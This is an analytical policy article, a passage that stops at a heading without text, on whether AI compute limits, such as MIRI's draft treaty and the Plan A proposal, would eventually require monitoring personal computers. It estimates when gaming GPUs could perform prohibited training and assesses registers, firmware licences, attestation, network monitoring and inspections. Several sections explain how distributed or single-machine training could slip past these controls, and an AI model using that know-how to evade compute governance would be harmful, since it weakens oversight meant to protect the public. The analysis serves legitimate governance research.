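# The surveillance needed to enforce AI compute limits on personal computers

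## What is a compute limit, and why might it reach personal computers?

A compute limit is a legal cap on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on how much computing hardware anyone may keep without monitoring. Some researchers want governments to adopt such limits because they expect sufficiently capable AI to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The strictest proposals would ban all training runs above the cap. No country has such a ban in force.

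*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed proposal for a compute limit. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The plan relies on the fact that training the most capable systems currently takes thousands of expensive chips, in buildings that governments can find, so a government can enforce the limit without inspecting home computers. Better methods and better chips could change that by making the same training possible on hardware that people own.

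### Compute, training and inference

In AI, "compute" means the calculation that goes into making or running a system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car travels. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed. A slow chip can still perform a large amount of compute if it runs long enough, just as a slow car can cover a long distance, and this affects how compute limits work.

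The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes it easy to underestimate how far apart they are. If 10^22 FLOP were a drive of one kilometre, 10^24 would be 100 kilometres and 10^26 would be 10,000 kilometres, about a quarter of the way round the Earth.

Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. People also use them for games, graphics and science. The GPUs that matter most for AI development are specialised ones in data centres. The best known, the H100 from the American company Nvidia, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025. Policy proposals often measure hardware in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, roughly a thousand trillion operations per second.

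Training creates or changes a model. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Most of the computation usually happens in pre-training, which uses a very large and varied body of data. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and other post-training, which generally takes far less compute. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question. One answer takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute for inference than it used for training. A person may therefore be able to run a model on a machine that could never have trained it.

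The proposed limits apply to training. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would require more invasive measures, which they give as a reason to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run.

### Why regulators measure compute

Compute is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. As developers increase compute, data and parameters together, a model's average error falls fairly smoothly, but practical abilities appear less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Small versions could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

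Regulators could test a model's abilities directly, but only once it exists, and experts disagree about how to run the tests. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Many of the records for that check already exist because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. For similar reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concludes that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny.

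Compute limits are also attractive because compute comes from physical objects that few firms can make. Nvidia designs the large majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, by Scher and colleagues' figures, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the consequences on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that replicating this supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, each drawing about as much power as an average American home. Satellites can spot the buildings and their transmission lines. Burying the lines would be slow and expensive,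 and the digging would be hard to conceal.

Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold applies to the companies that can afford them and leaves universities, small firms and individuals alone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that this protection could weaken, since a fixed threshold covers more people as the price of compute falls. It also notes that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, and that improvements made after training can have the same effect as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Some specialised models, in biology for example, may be dangerous at a scale too small for any practical threshold to catch. The article therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer examination.

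Existing law uses compute in roughly that way. The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties above 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, and California's SB 53 does so above 10^26, according to AGORA's copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). A developer who crosses the European line must notify the Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. Since January 2026, the Californian law has required developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

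Neither law prohibits a training run because of its size. Moses noted in November, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), that nothing in California sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

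### The limits in the proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues would ban new training starting at one hundredth of the compute that triggers California's reporting duties. The last column below assumes 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, an assumption they consider realistic but optimistic.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft treaty | Time needed on 16 H100s |
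|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | A week to two years |
| Fine-tuning or other post-training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than about ten weeks |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
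| Holding a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities under monitoring | Not applicable |

Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so the paper's proposed limits are set cautiously low. The 10^24 FLOP limit is a little below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower limit, on post-training, is meant for models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but the paper considers it feasible to stop people from making large modifications to them.

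The cluster limit keeps personal computers out of the scheme. The FLOP thresholds cap the total amount of computation, while the cluster limit caps its speed, and inspectors have little need to monitor hardware that is too slow to reach the prohibited total in a useful time. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which the paper calls somewhat impractical. It concedes that people could pass the 10^22 threshold on undeclared chips. A larger gap is that someone with 16 undeclared H100s could pass the post-training limit in a little over ten weeks. For hardware below the cluster limit, that rule therefore already relies mostly on people obeying the law.

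Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. According to the paper, nobody would cross the line by accident because of a few old game consoles. But the exemption depends on quantity, not the kind of machine. The draft's definition of an AI chip includes GPUs in general, and may extend to hardware designed for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed for AI. A "cluster" includes chips in one place, chips joined by connections faster than those found outside data centres, and chips in different places that work together on one task. A large enough group of volunteers who pooled their gaming computers over the internet to train a model would seem to count as a cluster.

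For smaller holdings, the draft would require only that governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips and detect new clusters being assembled. It considers but rejects registering every chip above one H100-equivalent, partly on the expectation that few such chips will remain unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the large clusters.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a tighter limit, which would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they argue that a limit set too high would kill everyone, while one set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, who would have to spend at least $270,000 to own nine of the chips. The difference is that large only if their view of the danger is right, and many experts do not share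 so strong a view. The burden on consumers would be small for now, because eight H100s are data-centre equipment, with the power and cooling needs that implies, and a household with a gaming computer would be nowhere near the limit.

### Why the exemption may not last

The people who propose these limits expect the exemption for personal computers to end unless something else changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. They write that if this continued, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and add that, whether or not it worked, "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so."

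The paper states this moral judgement without arguing for it, and uses it to support restricting research into better algorithms instead, so that the question of home computers never arises. The judgement still carries some weight as an admission, because the paper holds that humanity's survival may depend on enforcing the limit, yet declines to recommend the surveillance that enforcement might one day need.

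Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that even under a complete ban, people could study existing language models and learn enough about how intelligence works to invent methods that evade the monitors. Their plan assumes that governments stop AI development soon. They say that other plans don't assume this, but would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately lower the FLOP thresholds or the permitted cluster size if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Scher and colleagues say that the cluster limit may have to come down, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents. They also say the treaty might need to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

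Lower limits are harder to police, however. The authors think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because anything smaller looked increasingly infeasible. A limit low enough to cover a single powerful home computer would be far below the size at which they are confident that inspectors could find the hardware.

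## When could prohibited training fit on hardware people own?

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming graphics card in 2025, can do about 210 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, according to Nvidia's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025). That is roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. No training job uses a chip's full theoretical speed, but 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one card does about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. It would take about 380 years to reach the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, and about 38,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

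Better methods, or algorithmic progress, would shorten these times. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after about five and a half years one card could take a year to train a model as capable as today's methods can produce with 10^24 FLOP. If the requirement falls sixtyfold a year, the wait is about a year and a half. Published estimates of the yearly reduction cover that whole range.

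### The arithmetic for one gaming card

The number of years until prohibited training needs only one GPU-year is the logarithm of the GPU-years it needs today divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. If it needs 380 GPU-years today and the yearly improvement is threefold, the wait is log 380 ÷ log 3, or 5.4 years.

Better hardware shortens the wait. Nvidia rates its top gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, at 71 trillion operations a second on the same measure, so speed roughly tripled in a little over four years, or grew about 28 percent a year. Some of that gain came from raising power draw from 350 watts to 575, and a household socket limits how much further it can rise. The table multiplies the two kinds of improvement together, on the generous assumption that the hardware trend continues.

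| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for 10^24 FLOP ability, today's card | The same, with cards improving | Wait for 10^26 FLOP ability, today's card | The same, with cards improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 12.6 years | 8.3 years | 22 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 5.4 years | 4.4 years | 9.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 2.4 years |

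The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more than anything else in the table. At the threefold rate, someone with four cards instead of one could do the training only fifteen months sooner. Models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already in wide use, so the level at which models become dangerous may be well above that. Even if it were 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times the highest figure in the table, the wait would grow by only about four years at the threefold rate and about one year at the sixtyfold rate.

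The draft treaty sets its limits in FLOP, so better training methods do not bring a home computer any closer to a prohibited run. A year of computation on an RTX 5090 is below even the 10^22 FLOP at which reporting would begin. But better methods let people do more with that legal amount, so regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they covered ordinary machines.

### What the estimates of progress measure

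The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 over that period. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out everything developers have since learned about improving a model after that stage.

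The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a blog post by the draft treaty's first author. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the lowest training compute fell. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall of nearly sixtyfold a year for 2023 to 2025, and the median line gives sixteenfold. One line implies a 30,000-fold fall each year and another only a twofold fall.

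A commenter objected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had made later models look better than they were. Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model, and the average dropped only to 44-fold. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's own estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is twentyfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

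These two estimates are far apart largely because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match an ability that a developer has already reached. Catch-up includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, and this can save a great deal of compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's capabilities using 3 percent of the compute.

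The sixtyfold rate measures catch-up, in which hobbyists reproduce what large companies have already done. It may describe the years before a ban quite well, but it is a poor guide to how fast home computers would approach abilities that no model has yet. If a ban worked, nobody would have trained the dangerous model, so hobbyists would have nothing to distil. They could still use existing models to reproduce those models' abilities with less compute.

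Most other estimates fall in between. Epoch AI calculates from its index of capabilities that developers need about six times less training compute each year for the same ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is ten times, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of two to fifty times. Ho warns that the evidence is shoddy. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and some calculations assume that all developers have equally good methods at the same time. Correcting that assumption could make the rate in one of Ho's own papers up to nine times slower.

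### Do the gains reach small machines?

These rates come mainly from models that companies trained in data centres. A home developer would benefit less if some improvements work well only at large scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern components from small language models one at a time and measured how much more training compute the models then needed to reach the same error. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they could test or find estimates for accounted for less than a factor of 100 at small scale, far short of 22,000.

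They then compared two designs at a range of sizes: the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 by extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. Most of this gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

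*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found a similarly slow rate in a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible. Judging by the winning entries, the compute needed fell only about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or perhaps 2.2-fold with better data included. The slowest row in the table is based on this result. The price of training fell much faster. Training GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, cost at least $43,000 in 2019 and $672 in 2024, but cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about ten in that drop.

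Applying the 1.6-fold rate directly to a gaming card would be a mistake. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP in their experiments and had to extend their trend across five orders of magnitude. A year on an RTX 5090 is not especially small by their measure, since it provides more than two thousand times the compute of their largest run and about a fifth of the 2023 budgets at which they estimate very large gains.

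By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that extra compute drove most progress among the most advanced models, while better techniques had their largest effects on less advanced ones. The compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period the paper covers. These findings are bad news for a compute limit if modest abilities are enough to be dangerous, but fairly reassuring otherwise.

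### Would progress slow if large experiments stopped?

A ban on large training runs might also slow algorithmic progress. If the best improvements help only at scale, researchers limited to small runs could not benefit from them and might not even notice them. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute might slow progress substantially for this reason. After reviewing past advances and running small tests, a University of Chicago team similarly concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them.

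I would not rely too heavily on this history, because researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to small machines while their compute budgets were growing every year. Under a long ban, those methods would be the only improvements that anyone outside a monitored facility could use.

AI systems that do research could also speed up AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't show whether running too few large experiments would stop the acceleration.

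The draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, so it does not depend on progress slowing by itself. If those restrictions failed, I think the threefold rate would be a reasonable middle case for the years after a ban, though the actual rate could be much higher or lower.

### Memory

A home developer would also run short of memory. A model takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. In a standard set-up, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for the gradient, which indicates how to adjust it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the adjustments. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about 2 billion parameters if we ignore the intermediate results of the calculation, which also need space.

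By a common rule of thumb, developers get the most from their compute when they train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. With one GPU-year, the best model size would then be nearly 5 billion parameters, and training it would need more than twice the card's memory. With 10^24 FLOP, it would be about 90 billion parameters, and the training state would fill 46 cards. A hobbyist could train a smaller model on more data, but this would use compute less efficiently.

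Several familiar techniques ease the memory constraint. Software can store the training state in fewer bits, or keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower to reach. It can also discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Someone adapting an existing model can freeze it in compressed form and train only a small set of added parameters, which is why fine-tuning at home is much easier than training from scratch.

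Fine-tuning also needs less compute. One card would take about 38 years to reach the draft treaty's fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP. At the threefold annual rate, a little over three years from now the same work would take one year. Nobody has a good measure of progress in post-training, so this is a rougher guess than the others.

Between 2020 and 2025, the top gaming card's speed tripled, but its memory grew only from 24 to 32 gigabytes. Limited memory may therefore delay the training of capable models on a single machine beyond the dates in the table, unless better methods also produce equally capable models with far fewer parameters.

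### Running a model and training one

Small models are becoming very capable, which can make home training seem closer than it is. Somala and Emberson (2025), in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, found that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. They caution that the real gap may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months for downloadable models of any size, many of which need more than a gaming card.

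These gaps measure how soon people can run a model that a company has trained and released. Running a model takes less memory than training one because it needs only the finished parameters, which software can compress to about half a byte each. A card that can train a model of about 2 billion parameters can therefore run one of 30 billion or more. Generating a token also takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, and training uses trillions of tokens. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model, as fitting on a consumer card. Training it took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP by Scher's figures, which would take the same card almost 300 years.

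If governments stopped large training runs, the supply of better models for home computers would mostly stop too, and the gap would widen. But a dangerous model that had already been released would be a much more urgent problem than home training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Barnett thinks that stopping people from running such a model could be effectively impossible once it was public and small enough for unmonitored machines.

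### Many machines linked together

The 380 years of work could also be split among home computers. If they could cooperate perfectly, 380 of these cards would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, even with no further progress in algorithms. Such a group would be illegal because it would be far over the draft treaty's cluster limit, which is equivalent to about 75 of the cards, but it would not be easy to detect.

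The obstacle is communication between chips, which must keep exchanging results when they train a model together. A home internet connection is much slower than the links inside a data centre, but researchers have been reducing how much the chips need to exchange. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a well-funded developer could use scattered hardware to evade compute limits, including the one in the draft treaty. The paper suggests countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

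Those measures would work better against a company that buys equipment in bulk and employs people who might talk than against volunteers who already own their computers, although a project that needed hundreds of volunteers would have trouble staying secret. Barnett also lists more intrusive options. Governments could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or have intelligence agencies search for the groups. Barnett accepts that competent adversaries might evade detection by internet providers.

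### When compute limits would stop working

Barnett writes that if algorithmic progress continues, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. This broad definition brings the date forward. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

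The 16 H100s that anyone could hold without monitoring would become capable of prohibited training well before a single gaming card, because together they are about 75 times as fast. At the threefold rate, they could match today's 10^26 FLOP models in a one-year run after a little under six years of progress, while a single gaming card would need nearly ten. Regulators would therefore have to deal with small businesses, universities and wealthy enthusiasts some years before they had any reason to inspect an ordinary home.

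Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in advance, because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities before training it, and so recommends acting early. The measures proposed for now target specialised AI chips. They include location tracking built into new chips and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing time from large data centres.

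## What monitoring of personal devices has been proposed?

Proposals for AI compute limits contain very little about personal computers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals but left consumer GPUs out of scope. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the most direct suggestion, in one line of a long list in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They write that governments could limit sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs, and might require monitoring of certain hardware. They rate the readiness of this measure as low, meaning it has no working prototype and important details are undefined. They hope consumer computers would stay exempt unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI work comes to need very little compute.

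Researchers designed most of the other measures for data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that serious effort could make verification work there within a few years. It also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices, though the example it gives is weapons rather than phones.

The table shows what each measure would mean in a home, roughly from least to most intrusive. Redesigned chips are hard to rank because they reveal nothing about their owners but would give them less control than a register would.

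| Measure | What the authority learns about a person | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or tax on sales | Nothing, if the manufacturer pays | Devices already sold, and misuse of new ones |
| Register of owners | Who owns which hardware, and where | What they do with it, and unreported resales |
| Redesigned chips | Nothing | Older chips, and training methods the designers did not foresee |
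| Firmware limits | Nothing if the limit is fixed; if a licence needs renewing, that the device is in use | Devices without the new firmware |
| Remote attestation | Which software the device has loaded, and possibly its location | Devices that never report, and misuse of approved software |
| Workload reports | When the person uses the device heavily, and roughly what for | Training that resembles permitted work |
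| Network monitoring | When the household exchanges data, how much and with whom | Training on a single machine |
| Home inspection | Potentially everything in the home | Homes that nobody has a reason to search |

### Limits on sales

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of where AI chips are. Extending such a register to gaming cards would give the authority the names and addresses of their owners, nearly all of whom have never trained a model, whereas a cap on total sales need not identify anybody. Even the register of chips above one H100-equivalent that was considered and rejected in the draft treaty would have left out the RTX 5090, which has about a fifth of an H100's speed.

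The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since tightened its draft treaty's definition of a cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. More than 40 RTX 5090s would exceed it, whereas the limit on computing speed alone allowed about 75. A household would still own far fewer than 40 gaming cards.

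Barnett proposes that small buyers should rent computing time. If the proposal covered gaming hardware, it would reveal more about users than a register would, because a cloud company knows who its customers are and when they use its machines.

### Controls inside the device

Barnett and colleagues list several measures, including hardware that can run a finished model but cannot train one efficiently. They rate its readiness as medium, meaning real-world use would take significant effort. People with such chips could keep using AI at home without reporting anything, but the chips would not protect against an already released model that was dangerous just to run.

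Firmware could also impose a limit. Three of the eight proposals include firmware licences, under which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid permission. Whoever issued the licences could disable a person's computer by refusing to renew one. The limit would be difficult to impose on existing hardware because, as Scher and colleagues point out, its owners could choose not to update the firmware.

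With remote attestation, a device sends an outsider a signed report of the software it has loaded. Barnett proposes that the next generation of AI chips include a location check that nobody could turn off. The chips would not function without proof of their location. A data centre stays in one place, so the check would reveal little about the people who work there, but in a laptop it would record the owner's movements.

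Workload reports would show what a device is doing. Five of the eight proposals require some reporting of compute use, again designed for large facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes research on using measurements from high-end GPUs to distinguish hidden training from physics simulations, graphics and inference. Similar reports from a home computer could show when someone was gaming, editing video or using a private chatbot.

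Barnett and colleagues include a measure that would select people by their work instead of their hardware. It would monitor AI researchers' computers to check that they are not doing prohibited research. The draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and it favors less invasive methods such as interviews. Monitoring researchers could still reach some personal computers long before an ordinary gaming card became dangerous.

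### Watching and searching homes

Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data transfers that linked computers make when they train a model together. Rahman thinks this would probably be ineffective, because encryption hides the content of the traffic and leaves only its volume and routing visible. Compute limits would reach ordinary homes if a single GPU became powerful enough for prohibited training. Network monitoring would be useless in that case, because a machine that trains a model by itself does not need to exchange data with other computers.

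Electricity records have a similar weakness. An RTX 5090 running constantly at full power would use about half as much electricity as an average American home, so a smart meter might register the increase, but it could not show whether the cause was AI training, a long rendering job or an electric heater. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring power use is already unreliable for much larger systems. Even 100 H100s draw no more power than a mid-size business, and there are millions of such businesses.

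The remaining option is physical inspection. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another party to the agreement suspects of a violation. MIRI would also allow random inspections. The cluster limit is low enough that inspections could already extend to private property, though neither kind is proposed as a way to search homes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, so a cluster of 16 could fit in a garage.

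Random searches would be a very poor way to find a small number of offenders. Suppose that 1,000 households were training prohibited models in a country with 130 million households, about as many as the United States has. Inspectors who searched 100,000 homes at random would expect to find fewer than one offender. To find more, they would need tips or data from the other measures to choose which homes to search.

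### Plan A's rules for consumer devices

*AI 2040*, a plan published by AI Futures Project in July 2026 and known as Plan A, gives the fullest treatment of consumer hardware, though it tries to avoid monitoring it. The plan recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors put the chance of something like this deal happening at 5 to 20 percent.

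The blogger Scott Alexander presented Plan A to his readers in *Introducing Plan A* and describes its consumer provisions in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan mainly regulates specialised AI chips. Their manufacturers, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and either government would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. After 2030, companies could not train new open-weight models, which anyone can download, but nobody would search personal computers for existing ones.

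Phones and computers are exempt because training one frontier model on them would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world today. According to Alexander, even the Chinese government could not secretly assemble that many. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

The exemption could end if an economic boom greatly increased the production of consumer hardware. If production were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A suggests two responses, which governments could combine:

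- **Cap-and-trade.** Governments would limit the total and let companies trade permits within it.
- **Redesign.** Manufacturers would change consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Under the combined policy, these chips would be exempt from the cap.

At present growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s. Alexander thinks a redesign is more likely, perhaps after a temporary tax that held demand at about its 2034 level. Buyers would not need a licence in either case.

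These rules are mild, and a tax or cap on manufacturers would give the government no information about individual buyers. But a percentage of all phones and computers is an awkward measure of risk, because a top gaming card is far more powerful than a typical phone. About 38,000 RTX 5090s could do 10^26 FLOP in a year if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. Home internet connections would make them much less efficient, and a frontier training run may be considerably larger than 10^26 FLOP. Still, someone who chose powerful hardware would need a much smaller share of the world's devices than the estimate suggests.

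### The comparison with controlled medicines

Critics called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that they resemble American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and protect their stock. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 and most people never notice the controls. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. He expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to make the industry one of the more heavily regulated in the country.

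Alexander adds that people already accept closer surveillance than this. Banks know where their customers buy sandwiches, and OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user to the police months before the user committed a mass shooting in Canada.

Some of his readers were unconvinced. One worried more about powerful home workstations, which hobbyists can build cheaply from old server parts, than about laptops, and objected strongly to any chip that let its manufacturer decide what the owner could run. This reader would accept limits only on hardware too powerful for a home, and only if the threshold rose as technology improved. The same reader answered the point about banks by saying that existing surveillance was bad too. Another reader asked why a few hobbyists' preferences should count for much if the alternative might be human extinction.

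The hobbyist mainly objects to losing control over what their own computer does. Alexander is right that a chip that cannot train AI need not spy on anyone, but this does not address that objection.

Readers also disagreed about whether such a chip is possible. Some objected that AI training and computer graphics both depend on linear algebra, so a chip that could not do the arithmetic would be useless for games. Others replied that AI chips are already specialised, and that restricting people to graphics cards makes training about ten times as expensive. If algorithmic progress continued at the threefold yearly rate, however, it would cancel that increase in about two years.

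### If a few devices were enough

Alexander's defence works well if, as Plan A assumes, dangerous training needs either AI chips or an enormous number of consumer devices. Better algorithms could undermine that assumption without any increase in production, so they would not set off a trigger based on production. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the share of the world's devices needed would fall from 5 to 10 percent today to between 0.02 and 0.04 percent after five years. After ten years, it would be 850 to 1,700 devices per billion.

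Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, which would delay the problem. But it would also require companies to publish the research behind their models so that competitors could reproduce them, and hobbyists could read that research too.

The comparison with medicines would also become less reassuring if the controlled product were a gaming card. Pharmacies must record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A needs no such record of consumers because its controlled product goes to data centres. The equivalent for gaming cards would be a register of the people who bought them.

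Alexander himself contrasts medicines with cocaine, whose prohibition led to unannounced drug raids and street searches. Illegal training on a few home computers would resemble the cocaine trade more than a pharmacy, since the authorities would be looking for small, hidden activity among a very large number of people. The same abuses might not follow, but the medicine comparison gives no reason to rule them out.

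Barnett and colleagues argue that targeted oversight now could reduce government intrusion later, because controlling dangerous AI after someone has developed it would take much more invasive measures. For personal computers, redesigned chips would be the most promising early step, since they require no reports or searches and only a few companies would have to make them. The chips would have to reach most homes before training became cheap enough to matter, and people can keep computers for a long time. For example, the reader who objected to restrictions on home workstations was still praising a machine built in 2016.

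## How can a computer prove to an outsider what it is running?

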